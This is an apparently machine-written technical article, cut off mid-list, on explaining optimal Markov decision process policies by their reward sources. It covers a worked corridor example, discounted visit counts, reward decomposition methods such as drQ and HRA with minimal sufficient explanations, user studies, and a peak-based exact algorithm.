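# Tracing an Optimal Policy Back to Its Reward Sources in a Markov Decision Process

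## Markov decision processes, reward sources and the question of what drives a policy

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each choice, and possibly chance, affects the situations that come later. Planners use such models to schedule maintenance, route robots and choose medical treatments. They are also the standard way to state the problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from numerical rewards how to act. Solving a Markov decision process means finding an optimal policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest expected reward from every situation, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

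A policy specifies which action to take but not why. In an example from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, a car in a racing game swerves, and one cannot tell from the swerve alone whether the program steered towards the goal or away from an obstacle. An optimal action can always be explained by saying that it leads to the highest expected future reward, but that is true of every optimal action in every process. Bertram and Wei (2018) point out in *Explainable Deterministic MDPs* that the choice is otherwise opaque, and they wanted to relate the policy back to particular rewards in the environment. Their problem is part of a field in which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of behaviour or a single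 action.

### States, actions and value

A Markov decision process has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of available actions for each state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A reward function assigns a number to each step. That number is often allowed to depend on both the state and the action, but in the example below it depends only on the state, so r(s) is enough.

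The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 from one step away and 7.29 from three. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, give an equivalent interpretation in which 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops at each step. At γ = 0.9, each step has a one in ten chance of ending the process, after which there are no more rewards.

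A policy π names an action for each state. Its value function V gives the expected discounted reward from each state, and it ties every state to the states that can follow it:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is therefore what it pays now plus the discounted average value of wherever the policy leads next. For an optimal policy, the best available action takes the place of the policy's fixed choice:

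V(s) = max over a of ( r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

This is the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The expression inside the outer brackets has a name of its own, Q(s, a): the value of taking action a first and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. Where two actions tie there are several optimal policies, though they all share the same V. (An agent trained in practice may follow none of them.)

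### Reward sources

A reward source is a state, event or component of the reward function that yields reward and can be named separately from the others. The process contains only the total reward, r(s), which can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. The modeller therefore chooses how to divide it into sources, usually preferring a division whose parts mean something to the person asking what drives the policy.

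Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad, shows how freely a reward can be divided into sources. Juozapaitis and colleagues started with five, a division they called natural: a penalty for crashing, a bonus for landing safely, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, and a "shaping" reward that guides the craft on the way down. They then split the shaping reward into parts for the craft's angle, its legs touching the ground, its closeness to the pad and its speed, which brought the total to eight. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list nine because they give each leg its own component.

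Programmers often write the rewards in such problems as sums of separate terms. MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, only had to expose the components already in the code of their test environments. In other cases, somebody has to choose the components. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, the designer of the explanation does this by splitting the reward into meaningful terms before the agent starts learning. Two careful designers could split the reward differently and so give different answers about which source matters for the same policy, without either being mistaken.

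### A corridor with three rewards

An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of nine cells, numbered 0 to 8. At every step it must move one cell left or right, and at either end it can only turn back. The agent receives a reward of 10 from source A on each visit to cell 0, 12 from source B on each visit to cell 8, and 2 from source C on each visit to cell 5. Moves are deterministic, the process never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. Should the agent's first step be left or right?

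Going left, the agent reaches cell 0 after three steps and collects 10, worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 at the start. It then has to step to cell 1 before returning, so it can collect the reward again every two steps. Each visit is therefore worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the previous one, and the left route is worth 7.29 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 7.29/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 38.37.

The factor is 1/(1 − 0.81) because the agent is not allowed to stand still. If it could stay on a rewarded cell, the factor would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, nearly twice as much. Bertram and Wei give the general form, in which a reward r at distance d that the agent can revisit every c steps is worth γᵈ × r/(1 − γᶜ), with c = 2 in the corridor.

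If the agent goes right, it passes through cell 5 after two steps and picks up C, worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. It reaches cell 8 after five steps and from then on moves back and forth between cells 8 and 7, which is worth 0.9⁵ × 12 × 5.263 = 37.29. The total is 38.91, so right is the optimal action by a margin of 0.55.

Other plans yield far less. Moving on and off cell 5 forever yields 8.53. Collecting C and then turning back for A yields 26.79, because the detour delays A by four steps.

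The same arithmetic from every cell gives the whole value function:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| V | 52.63 | 47.37 | 42.63 | 38.91 | 43.24 | 48.04 | 51.16 | 56.84 | 63.16 |
| Optimal move | right (forced) | left | left | right | right | right | right | right | left (forced) |

The start cell has the lowest value of the nine. It lies between two regions of higher value, which is why the decision there is so close.

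### Value iteration

Listing routes is impractical for larger problems, so the standard method is value iteration. It starts with a guess for V, usually zero everywhere, and puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation to get a new V for every state. It repeats this sweep until the values almost stop changing. If the initial guess is zero, then after k sweeps V gives, for each state, the best discounted reward that the agent can collect from k cells in a row, counting the one it starts in.

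In the corridor, value iteration needs 28 sweeps to settle on the optimal first step from cell 3, which is right. From the fourth sweep to the twenty-seventh, left is the better move, so a planner that looked 20 steps ahead would send the agent to A. A is two steps nearer than B, so over any finite horizon the left route allows one more visit to its end cell than the right route. Discounting gradually shrinks this advantage as the sweeps continue, and right is the better move from the twenty-eighth sweep on.

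### Discounted visit counts

There is a second way to compute the value of a policy, and it is the more useful one for tracing value to its origins. Fix a policy and a start state. The discounted visit count of a state s is the expected number of visits to it, with a visit at step t counting only γᵗ:

N(s) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s at step t), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The value of the policy is the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t. The expected reward at step t is itself a sum over states, of the probability of being there times r(s). Discounting keeps all these sums finite, so one may add them up in the other order, state by state instead of step by step, and the result is

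V(start) = Σ N(s) × r(s), summing over all states s.

Khan and colleagues build their explanations on this identity and call the counts occupancy frequencies. They compute the counts from a relation that mirrors the Bellman equation but runs forward along the path. The count of a state is 1 if it is the start state (otherwise 0), plus γ times the counts of the states that lead into it, each weighted by the probability of that transition. When the agent goes right in the corridor, it can enter cell 8 only from cell 7, so the count of cell 8 is 0.9 times cell 7's count of 3.45, or 3.11.

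Other papers present the same quantity differently. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) counts visits to state-action pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) multiplies the counts by 1 − γ so that they sum to one and can serve as shares. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) uses matrix notation and writes the value of a policy as V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. The visit counts are the entries of (I − γP)⁻¹, with one row for each start state.

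For the two routes from cell 3 the counts work out as follows.

| Source | Reward per visit | Count going right | Value going right | Count going left | Value going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cell 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.84 | 38.37 |
| B (cell 8) | 12 | 3.11 | 37.29 | 0 | 0 |
| C (cell 5) | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |
| All cells | | 10 | 38.91 | 10 | 38.37 |

The discounted visit counts for the nine cells sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under any policy, so the policy affects only how those visits are distributed among the cells.

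### Which reward is responsible?

The table seems to show that B drives the policy, since B supplies 37.29 of the 38.91 that the agent expects, or 96 per cent. The agent heads for B and stays next to it forever.

Yet B alone would not have brought the agent there. Without C, the right route is worth 37.29 and the left 38.37, so the agent would go left. C supplies 4 per cent of the right route's value, but those 1.62 points are about three times the margin by which the right route beats the left. On this view C is responsible, although it could never have attracted the agent alone.

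The agent never visits A, so A contributes nothing to the value of the optimal policy and would not appear in a record of the rewards the agent collects. But C changes the agent's choice only because A is in the corridor. Without A, the agent would go right with or without C, so any explanation that names C as the reason for going right also depends on A.

A source that supplies a lot of reward may also have little influence on the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate this with a component that has a large value but hardly affects the agent's choice, because the agent receives most of that value whichever action it takes.

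The question is hard partly because "drives" can mean providing the most reward, making the difference to which route is optimal, or having a share of the credit. The answer also depends on how the rewards are divided into sources. Suppose a modeller treats the 12 points in cell 8 as two sources, worth 10 and 2. The smaller source then decides the route just as C does, since without it the value of the right route falls to 32.70. If the modeller instead groups B and C together as "the rewards on the right", the puzzle disappears, but the description no longer shows that a small reward in cell 5 decided the route.

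The answer also depends on the start state. From cell 4, the agent would go right even if C gave no reward, and from cell 2 it goes left despite C's reward. C changes the optimal action in one of the nine cells, so a statement such as "C drives the policy" is incomplete without the state in which the agent is choosing.

### One start state instead of all of them

Nine values fit in a small table, but the tables for real problems quickly become too large, because each extra fact the state must record multiplies the number of states. If C gave its reward only once, the state would have to include whether the agent had already collected it, and the corridor would have 18 states. With twenty such one-off rewards, it would have more than nine million. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, and at a million positions a second, a single sweep of value iteration would take about three million years.

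Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) observed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that for problems of that size, even reading the transition probabilities or writing down a policy is infeasible. With N states, the first can take time proportional to N², and the second takes space proportional to N. They proposed planning for one state at a time. Their algorithm uses a simulator to grow a tree of possible futures from the current state, trying each action a fixed number of times at every node, and then works back from the leaves to find a near-optimal first action. The running time does not depend on N, but it grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and they prove that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

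Even in the corridor, the standard bound requires searching about 52 steps ahead to ensure that the rewards beyond the tree's depth are worth less than 0.5 in total, roughly the margin between left and right. A tree that deep can contain up to 2⁵² sequences of moves, about 4.5 quadrillion, unless the search detects repeated cells. The search then returns an action and its estimated value, but doesn't show which rewards the value came from.

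An explanation for one start state must include which rewarded states the optimal path reaches, how soon it reaches them and how often it returns, along with the same facts about the best alternative. This is less information than V at every state, and it is of a different kind. For cell 3, the facts are three distances, three reward sizes, the two-step cycle and the discount factor. Adding a thousand cells of unrewarded side passages would make the value function a hundred times larger but change none of these facts, as long as the passages offered no shortcut.

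Khan and colleagues partly achieve this. They explain the action in one given state, using one term for each value that a part of the reward can take, instead of the plain sum's one term per state. For a system that advised university students on their courses, this left at most four terms. But their method requires an already computed optimal policy, and finding the visit counts means solving a system of equations, which in general takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of states. Producing the short explanation can therefore take as much computation as evaluating the policy in every state.

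Bertram and Wei try to avoid that computation as well. For a given start state, they determine which rewards the agent will collect, whether it will collect each once or forever, and where it will end up, without first computing the full value function or the optimal policy. Their method is restricted to problems in which nothing is random, the process never ends, all rewards are positive and depend only on the state, and the agent can reach any state from any other. The corridor meets all these conditions.

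## Splitting value by source: what each reward pays and why one action beats another

Once a planner has found the optimal policy, the most direct way to trace it back to its rewards is to compute the value from each source separately. Each action then has one value per source instead of a single total. Researchers call this reward decomposition. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières counted ten works that explain an agent's action by the rewards it can expect, and eight of them use reward decomposition.

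### One value for each source

Suppose the reward is a sum of components, r(s) = Σ r_c(s), with one component for each source c. In the corridor, r_A is 10 in cell 0 and zero everywhere else. Now fix a policy π and let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so Q splits in the same way as the reward:

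Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summing over all sources c.

Each term is a component Q-value, and it has a Bellman equation of its own. To derive it, separate what source c pays now from what it pays later. The current state pays r_c(s). In the next state s′ the policy takes the action π(s′), and what the source pays from there on is Q_c(s′, π(s′)), which arrives one step later and so shrinks by a factor of γ. Averaging over the possible next states gives

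Q_c(s, a) = r_c(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q_c(s′, π(s′)).

This equation uses the next action that the whole policy prescribes rather than maximizing over actions, even where a different action would bring in more of source c. If π is optimal, π(s′) is the action whose components have the largest sum.

When the first action is the one the policy chooses, the component Q-value is the source's received value, the part of the state's value that comes from that source under the policy. It equals the discounted visit counts times the source's rewards, so it is proportional to those rewards as long as the policy stays the same.

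In cell 3, the component Q-values for moving right are 37.29 from B and 1.62 from C, and the one for moving left is 38.37 from A. These are the amounts already worked out for the two routes. The received values also divide the corridor into three parts, with all the value coming from A in cells 0 to 2, from B and C in cells 3 to 5, and from B alone in cells 6 to 8.

The split is not always unique. If C's reward were 0, A's and B's were both 10, and the agent started in cell 4, moving in either direction would have a value of 34.53. That value would come entirely from A or entirely from B, depending on how the policy broke the tie.

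### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one list of component Q-values from the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂), for each source c.

A positive difference is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative one is a reason not to. Comparing right (a₁) with left in cell 3 gives differences of −38.37 for A, +37.29 for B and +1.62 for C, which add up to right's margin of 0.55.

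Subtracting removes whatever both actions have in common. Suppose B also gave 1 point in every cell of the corridor. Discounted visit counts always sum to 10 there, so B's component would rise by 10 for every action. A chart of the raw values would make B look more important, but the differences between actions would not change. A component like the one MacGlashan and colleagues describe, with a large value but little influence on the choice, is therefore close to zero after subtraction.

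The rejected action is only a single step, however, and after it the agent follows its usual policy. This matters in cell 4, as the calculation for three neighbouring cells shows:

| Cell | Comparison | A | B | C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left over right | +42.63 | −33.56 | −1.46 | 7.61 |
| 3 | right over left | −38.37 | +37.29 | +1.62 | 0.55 |
| 4 | right over left | 0 | +7.87 | +0.34 | 8.22 |

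A plays no part in the explanation for cell 4, because an agent that steps left from there reaches cell 3, where the optimal policy sends it back right. The explanation therefore compares going to B now with going to B two steps later. Someone who asks "why right?" in cell 4 may well mean "why not go to A?", which requires comparing two whole routes. From cell 4, going to A is worth 34.53, while going right is worth 41.44 from B and 1.80 from C.

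### The smallest set of reasons that settles the choice

Three differences are easy to read, but many reward functions have more components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where agents learn from the sum of more than ten types of reward. To shorten long lists of differences, they define a minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of a set of reasons for the action (MSX⁺) and a set of reasons against it (MSX⁻).

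Let d be the total disadvantage of a₁, which is the sum of |Δ_c| over all sources with a negative difference. Then

MSX⁺ = the smallest set of sources whose differences Δ_c sum to more than d.

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum is chosen. Adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds d gives this set.

The reasons against the action have to show why MSX⁺ could not be smaller. Let v be the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without its smallest member. Then

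MSX⁻ = the smallest set of sources whose negative differences have a total size greater than v.

In cell 3, the disadvantage of going right is d = 38.37, all of it from A. B is the largest reason for going right, but its 37.29 is less than d. Adding C brings the sum to 38.91, which exceeds d, so MSX⁺ is B and C. Without C, the sum is v = 37.29. A's 38.37 exceeds v by itself, so MSX⁻ is A. Right therefore beats left because of B and C together, and C is needed because A outweighs B alone.

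This shows that C matters even though it supplies only 4 per cent of the value. The set includes both B and C without ranking them or dividing the credit between them, although B contributes 23 times as much. It also saves no space here, since all three sources appear. The explanation is shorter in cell 2, where A alone outweighs everything on the right, B is the main reason against, and C is left out. In cell 4, no source favours going left, so both sets are empty under the convention that Juozapaitis and colleagues use for an action that is better in every respect.

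### Explanations from expected visits

The idea of a minimal sufficient explanation is ten years older. Khan and colleagues built theirs from their visit-count terms, each of which is an expected number of visits times the reward that those visits pay. They sort the terms by how much each adds and keep the first k, where k is the smallest number for which

(sum of the k terms kept) + (visits for each omitted term × the lowest possible reward) > Q(s, a) for every other action a.

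The second part is a worst-case assumption about everything the explanation leaves out. If the inequality still holds under this assumption, the terms kept are enough to prove that the action is optimal. Khan and colleagues also prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change which terms they keep.

In cell 3 the lowest reward is zero, so omitted terms add nothing. B's term alone is less than the value of going left, but adding C's is enough to reach it. The result is again B and C, which a user would take to mean that going right leads to cell 8 about 3.11 times and to cell 5 about 0.81 times.

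The two methods can also give different explanations, because Khan and colleagues require the terms to exceed the full value of the alternative, while Juozapaitis and colleagues require them to exceed only its advantages. Stepping left from cell 4 is still worth 35.02, so Khan and colleagues' method would include B, whose term of 41.44 exceeds that, while the later method includes nothing. Juozapaitis and colleagues consider the older definition stricter and likely to give longer explanations, and they note that it doesn't show the user any reasons against the action.

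Khan and colleagues tried the method on two problems. The first was the course-advising system, which recommends pairs of electives to students who have three terms to pass six electives across at least three subject areas. It has 117.4 million states, and its transition probabilities come from the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. The second was a system that prompts people with dementia through washing their hands. It has 207,360 states and 19 reward terms, and a nurse or carer would read its explanations.

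The explanations were short. In course advising, one term was enough for 134 starting states, and the other 48 needed two. In handwashing, none of 382 starting states needed more than six of the 19 terms. Close decisions tended to need more terms. In course advising, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent of the best where one term was enough, and 81 per cent where two were needed. Once the optimal policy and the second-best action had been computed, a laptop of the time produced an explanation in about one second for course advising and four seconds for handwashing.

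Khan and colleagues then showed 37 computer science students three recommendations with explanations from the system and two with explanations by human advisors. In 59 per cent of cases the students said they understood the system's explanation without further information, and in 71 per cent they said it helped them decide. They had disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of these. Most of the remaining disagreement came from things the model left out, such as a student's interests. When asked what convinced them most, 57 per cent chose both kinds of explanation together, 32 per cent the advisors' alone and 11 per cent the system's alone. The study recorded the students' opinions but did not test whether they had understood the system correctly.

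### Why every component needs the same policy

There is a simpler way to get a list of values, which is to treat each source as if it were the only one, learn its values separately and add them up. The trouble is that each source's values then assume the policy that is best for that source. In cell 3 of the corridor the two approaches give:

| Source | Right, shared policy | Right, own best policy | Left, shared policy | Left, own best policy |
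|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 31.08 | 38.37 | 38.37 |
| B | 37.29 | 37.29 | 0 | 30.21 |
| C | 1.62 | 8.53 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Sum | 38.91 | 76.90 | 38.37 | 75.48 |

The separate values for moving right come from different policies, in which the agent turns back to A, goes on to B or stays next to C. The agent can't do all three at once, and the values add up to nearly twice what any single policy can collect. Adding the best value for each source never underestimates the best total under one policy, and the two are equal only when a single policy is best for every source.

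In this corridor, the inflated sums are still highest for the correct move in every cell. If C's reward were 1 instead of 2, they would be higher for the wrong move in cell 3. Left would be optimal there, at 38.37 against 38.10 for right, but the separate values would add up to 72.64 for right and 72.03 for left. Even where the action is correct, the explanation can mislead. A chart of the separate values shows a bar of 31.08 for A under moving right, although an agent that goes right never visits cell 0.

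Researchers first split rewards to speed up learning, and later to explain decisions. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which Harm van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns each component separately in this way. It did well on the problems they tried, but Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that its policy can be arbitrarily bad no matter how long it trains.

They compare it with two alternatives that differ in which next action a′ they use in the update. After each step, a learning agent moves its estimate Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′). HRA uses the action that is best for component c. A method introduced by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars in 2003 uses the action the agent actually takes next, following a standard learning rule called SARSA. All components then share one policy, but that policy includes the random moves the agent makes to explore during training.

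Those random moves change the values used in the explanation. Suppose the agent in the corridor chose its direction at random on one step in ten. Moving left from cell 3 would then be worth 34.35 from A, 1.58 from B and 0.08 from C, although an agent that had stopped exploring would get nothing from B or C by going left. The margin in favour of right would shrink from 0.55 to 0.02. Exploring less does not solve the problem, because the explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent can learn those only by trying them.

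Juozapaitis and colleagues choose the action with the highest sum over all components, and call their method decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. They prove that if the agent keeps a table of values and tries every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates, every component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The usual proof for Q-learning does not apply directly, because a component's update is guaranteed to bring its estimates closer to the truth only after the overall best action stops changing, which happens after a finite number of updates.

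An actor-critic agent, which has one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value, can meet the requirement by design. MacGlashan and colleagues give the value network one output per reward component and train the acting network on a weighted sum of the outputs. All the outputs evaluate the same policy because there is only one acting network.

Researchers still use separate policies when the aim is to improve learning. In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) train agents that split every reward into a positive and a negative part and learn a policy for each. Earlier agents of this kind trained the two policies largely independently. Wang and Uchibe penalise each policy for straying from the other, and report safer and more stable learning in robot navigation. But the two parts still follow different policies, and the robot acts on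 a mixture of them during training, so their values do not match the rewards it will receive.

### Faults that the split exposed

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained neural-network versions of all three methods on two problems. One of them, CliffWorld, is a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures, one worth 1 and the other 15. An episode ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a cliff or the monster. The grid is small enough to compute the true component values exactly. The networks based on drQ and SARSA learned the optimal policy and came very close to the true values, but the HRA network didn't learn the optimal policy or come very close to the true values.

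In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ended, when a single step up would have collected the treasure. The component values explain this. The agent's estimate for the treasure was reasonable, but it also expected gold from every action except going up. The gold component was calculated as if the agent would follow the best policy for gold alone and go back for the gold, which taking the treasure would rule out by ending the episode. The treasure component was calculated as if the agent would take the treasure later. The total for moving right therefore included both rewards, so the agent kept choosing it and collected neither.

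In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent learned to crash. The reward differences showed that it preferred leaving the engines off because that avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. The other two agents landed safely. Even close to the ground, their minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad. The rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence on that decision or most others. However, the share attributed to shaping depends on how the designer wrote the reward.

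The split also revealed a fault in training. Some components of the HRA agent had huge positive values although they could only receive penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the standard algorithm they used to adjust the networks, which produced small positive values early in training. The learning rule fed these values back into its targets, and the error grew. The error would probably have gone unnoticed in a single total, since a total can legitimately be positive.

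### Do the explanations help people?

Those findings came from experts inspecting their own agents. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent make 14 choices about which object to attack in a simple strategy game, and predicted each choice before seeing it. One group also saw bars showing the component Q-values for six types of reward, a second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, all the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

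People who saw the bars gave better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012), but the only individual group that did significantly better than the control group was the one with both kinds of explanation (p = 0.005). When participants predicted the agent's choices, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group best on three of the 14 decisions. On another, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the bars did not show. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the combined explanation also required disproportionate mental effort.

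Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. After training, the agent never seemed to attack a friend if it had any other option. But it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and SARSA included the penalties for those attacks in its value estimates. The bars therefore revealed a real fault in the estimates, but they would have misled anyone who read them as a forecast of the agent's future rewards.

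Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) found the clearest benefit in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents with different priorities for a motorway driving game and for Pacman, and asked people recruited online which of two rewards an agent prioritised. After screening, 127 participants remained for driving and 159 for Pacman. Some saw component bars and some did not. The situations they saw were either randomly sampled or selected because the agent's choice made a big difference to its expected reward.

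The bars improved the answers in both games, with p-values below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Pacman. Choosing important situations helped only in Pacman, and only for people without bars. For one driving agent with close priorities (8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes), people with bars and important situations were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for bars and random situations and 18 per cent for random situations alone. The bars did not make people more confident in their answers.

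The effect may not be due to the bars alone, because the groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos. The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because participants could often read the answer directly from the chart. That may be why the effect was clearer than in the strategy game, where people had to describe and predict decisions.

The agents in this study used HRA, with each component learning from its own best action. The bars showed the numbers that the agents added up to choose an action, so they were a fair guide to an agent's priorities. However, they were not received values, and a participant who used them to judge how much reward the agent would go on to collect from each source could have badly overestimated it.

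The Pacman agents also show why it is hard to infer priorities from the reward function. An ordinary pill is worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, yet the agent that learned from these rewards without any reweighting concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze contains so many of them that their small rewards outweighed the larger but rarer ones.

### Letting software find the components

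All these methods need a reward that someone has already divided. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early attempt to remove this requirement, using a network that learned to divide the total reward into a fixed number of channels. With two channels on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, one came to respond mostly to refilling oxygen and the other to shooting sharks. The channels were unlabeled, however, so the researchers had to work out what each one represented from saliency maps and from videos of agents that followed only one channel.

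Language models offer another way to separate the rewards, because a trained agent's reward function is usually code with meaningful names in it. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses several copies of a language model, each with different instructions, to answer questions about an agent in plain English. When a user asks what the agent expects to gain from an action, one copy reads the Python code of the reward function, identifies its parts and rewrites it to return each part separately. If the new code fails to run, or another copy judges that it does not do what the user asked, a third copy suggests corrections and the first tries again.

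Their test problem was an industrial control task in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks and the agent has to keep the lower two at set levels. The reward penalizes the error in each lower tank and, less heavily, abrupt changes to the pumps. To get the component values, the system runs the trained agent forward in a simulator and adds up each part of the reward over time. Every part comes from the same simulated run, so the method meets the shared-policy requirement without retraining. In one case, the result showed that the agent first reduced the error in one lower tank and only later the errors in both. The method needs a simulator, and when outcomes are partly random, a single run only approximates the expected values.

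With a few examples in its instructions, the best language model chose the correct type of explanation for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions. This figure doesn't measure how well the model split the reward. The components must add up to the original reward at every step, which is easy to check, but a plant operator still has to judge whether they are the components he or she would want to know about.

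## Storing the value function as a short list of peaks

Reward decomposition starts from an optimal policy that a planner has already found. In *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018) instead build the optimal values directly from the sizes and positions of the rewards. They do this for problems like the corridor, which are deterministic, never end and have only a few rewards, all of them positive.

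The method treats the problem as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each move, and counts the moves from each state to each reward. The value function has a peak at every rewarded state and shrinks by a factor of γ with each step away from it, so a list of the peaks can replace the table of values.

### The value of a single source

Suppose only one state, g, gives a reward r. As in the corridor, d is the distance from state s to g, and c is the number of steps between visits to g. The smallest possible c is the length of the shortest cycle through g, which can be more than 2 on a graph with one-way moves.

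The agent earns something only when it is in g, so two plans differ in value only if they reach g at different times. The first visit cannot come before step d, and each later visit comes at least c steps after the previous one. Discounting makes an earlier visit worth more than a later one, so the best plan is to go straight to g and then return as quickly as possible every time:

V(s) = γᵈ r + γᵈ⁺ᶜ r + γᵈ⁺²ᶜ r + … = γᵈ × r/(1 − γᶜ)

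Bertram and colleagues prove the same result by working outwards from g one step at a time. The formula gives the exact value in a single calculation, which is no harder when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Baseline, combined and delta peaks

With several sources, the height of each peak depends on how the agent collects the reward there.

A baseline peak belongs to a source that the agent returns to forever without meeting another source on the way round. Its height is the single-source value at d = 0:

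baseline = r/(1 − γᶜ)

In the corridor this gives 63.16 for B, 52.63 for A and 10.53 for C.

A combined peak forms when the shortest cycle at one source passes through a second source, so that the agent collects both forever. On a grid the two must be in neighbouring cells. If the larger reward is r₁ and the smaller is r₂, the height in the cell of the larger is

combined = r₁/(1 − γ²) + γ × r₂/(1 − γ²)

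The corridor has no combined peak, but moving C from cell 5 to cell 7 would create one. The agent would then alternate between collecting 12 points and 2 points, which would raise the peak in cell 8 to 72.63. C would add 6.91, instead of 1.62, to the value of going right from cell 3.

A delta peak belongs to a source that the agent collects once on its way to another peak. Its height is the reward plus the value that the other peak already gives that cell:

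delta = r + γᵈ × (height of the other peak)

For C the other peak is B, three steps further on, so the height is 2 + 0.9³ × 63.16 = 48.04.

The value of a state is the largest amount that reaches it from any peak. In cell 3, B's peak gives 37.29, A's gives 38.37 and C's gives 38.91, so the value is 38.91. C's peak includes the value of going on to B, so a reward of 2 can have a peak nearly as high as A's.

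### Why the agent ends up on a two-step cycle

These definitions assume that an optimal path always ends on a shortest cycle. Bertram and colleagues also assume this, without proving it, when they prove that the agent collects each reward either once or forever. The assumption has a short proof when the agent can reverse every move.

An agent following a fixed policy through a finite number of states eventually revisits a state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Let m be the state with the highest value on that cycle, and n the state that comes after it. From n the agent can go on to the next state of the cycle, whose value is at most that of m, or step back to m. It receives the same reward in n either way, because rewards depend only on the state. Stepping back is therefore at least as good as going on, and the agent loses nothing by alternating between m and n forever. This is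 why a combined peak on a grid never needs more than two sources.

The argument fails if some moves are one-way. Suppose three states, X, Y and Z, each give a reward of 10, and the agent can move from X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z to X, but not in reverse. Each state also has an unrewarded side state that the agent can step into and out of. The shortest cycle at each rewarded state takes two steps and is worth 52.63. Going round all three takes three steps but collects 10 at every step, so it is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

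This graph meets all the conditions that Bertram and colleagues set. Yet a list built from shortest cycles would start with one of the three states at 52.63, add the other two as delta peaks at 57.37 and 61.63, and so undervalue all of them. It would also wrongly suggest that the agent settles beside one source and collects the other two only once. The conditions should therefore include reversible moves, or some other guarantee that shortest cycles are enough. An ordinary grid and the corridor both satisfy this condition.

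### The Exact algorithm

Bertram and colleagues call their method for several sources Exact. It works as follows:

1. Set the value of every state to zero. Compute a baseline peak for each source and a combined peak for each pair of neighbouring sources.
2. For every source not yet used, compute a delta peak from the current values.
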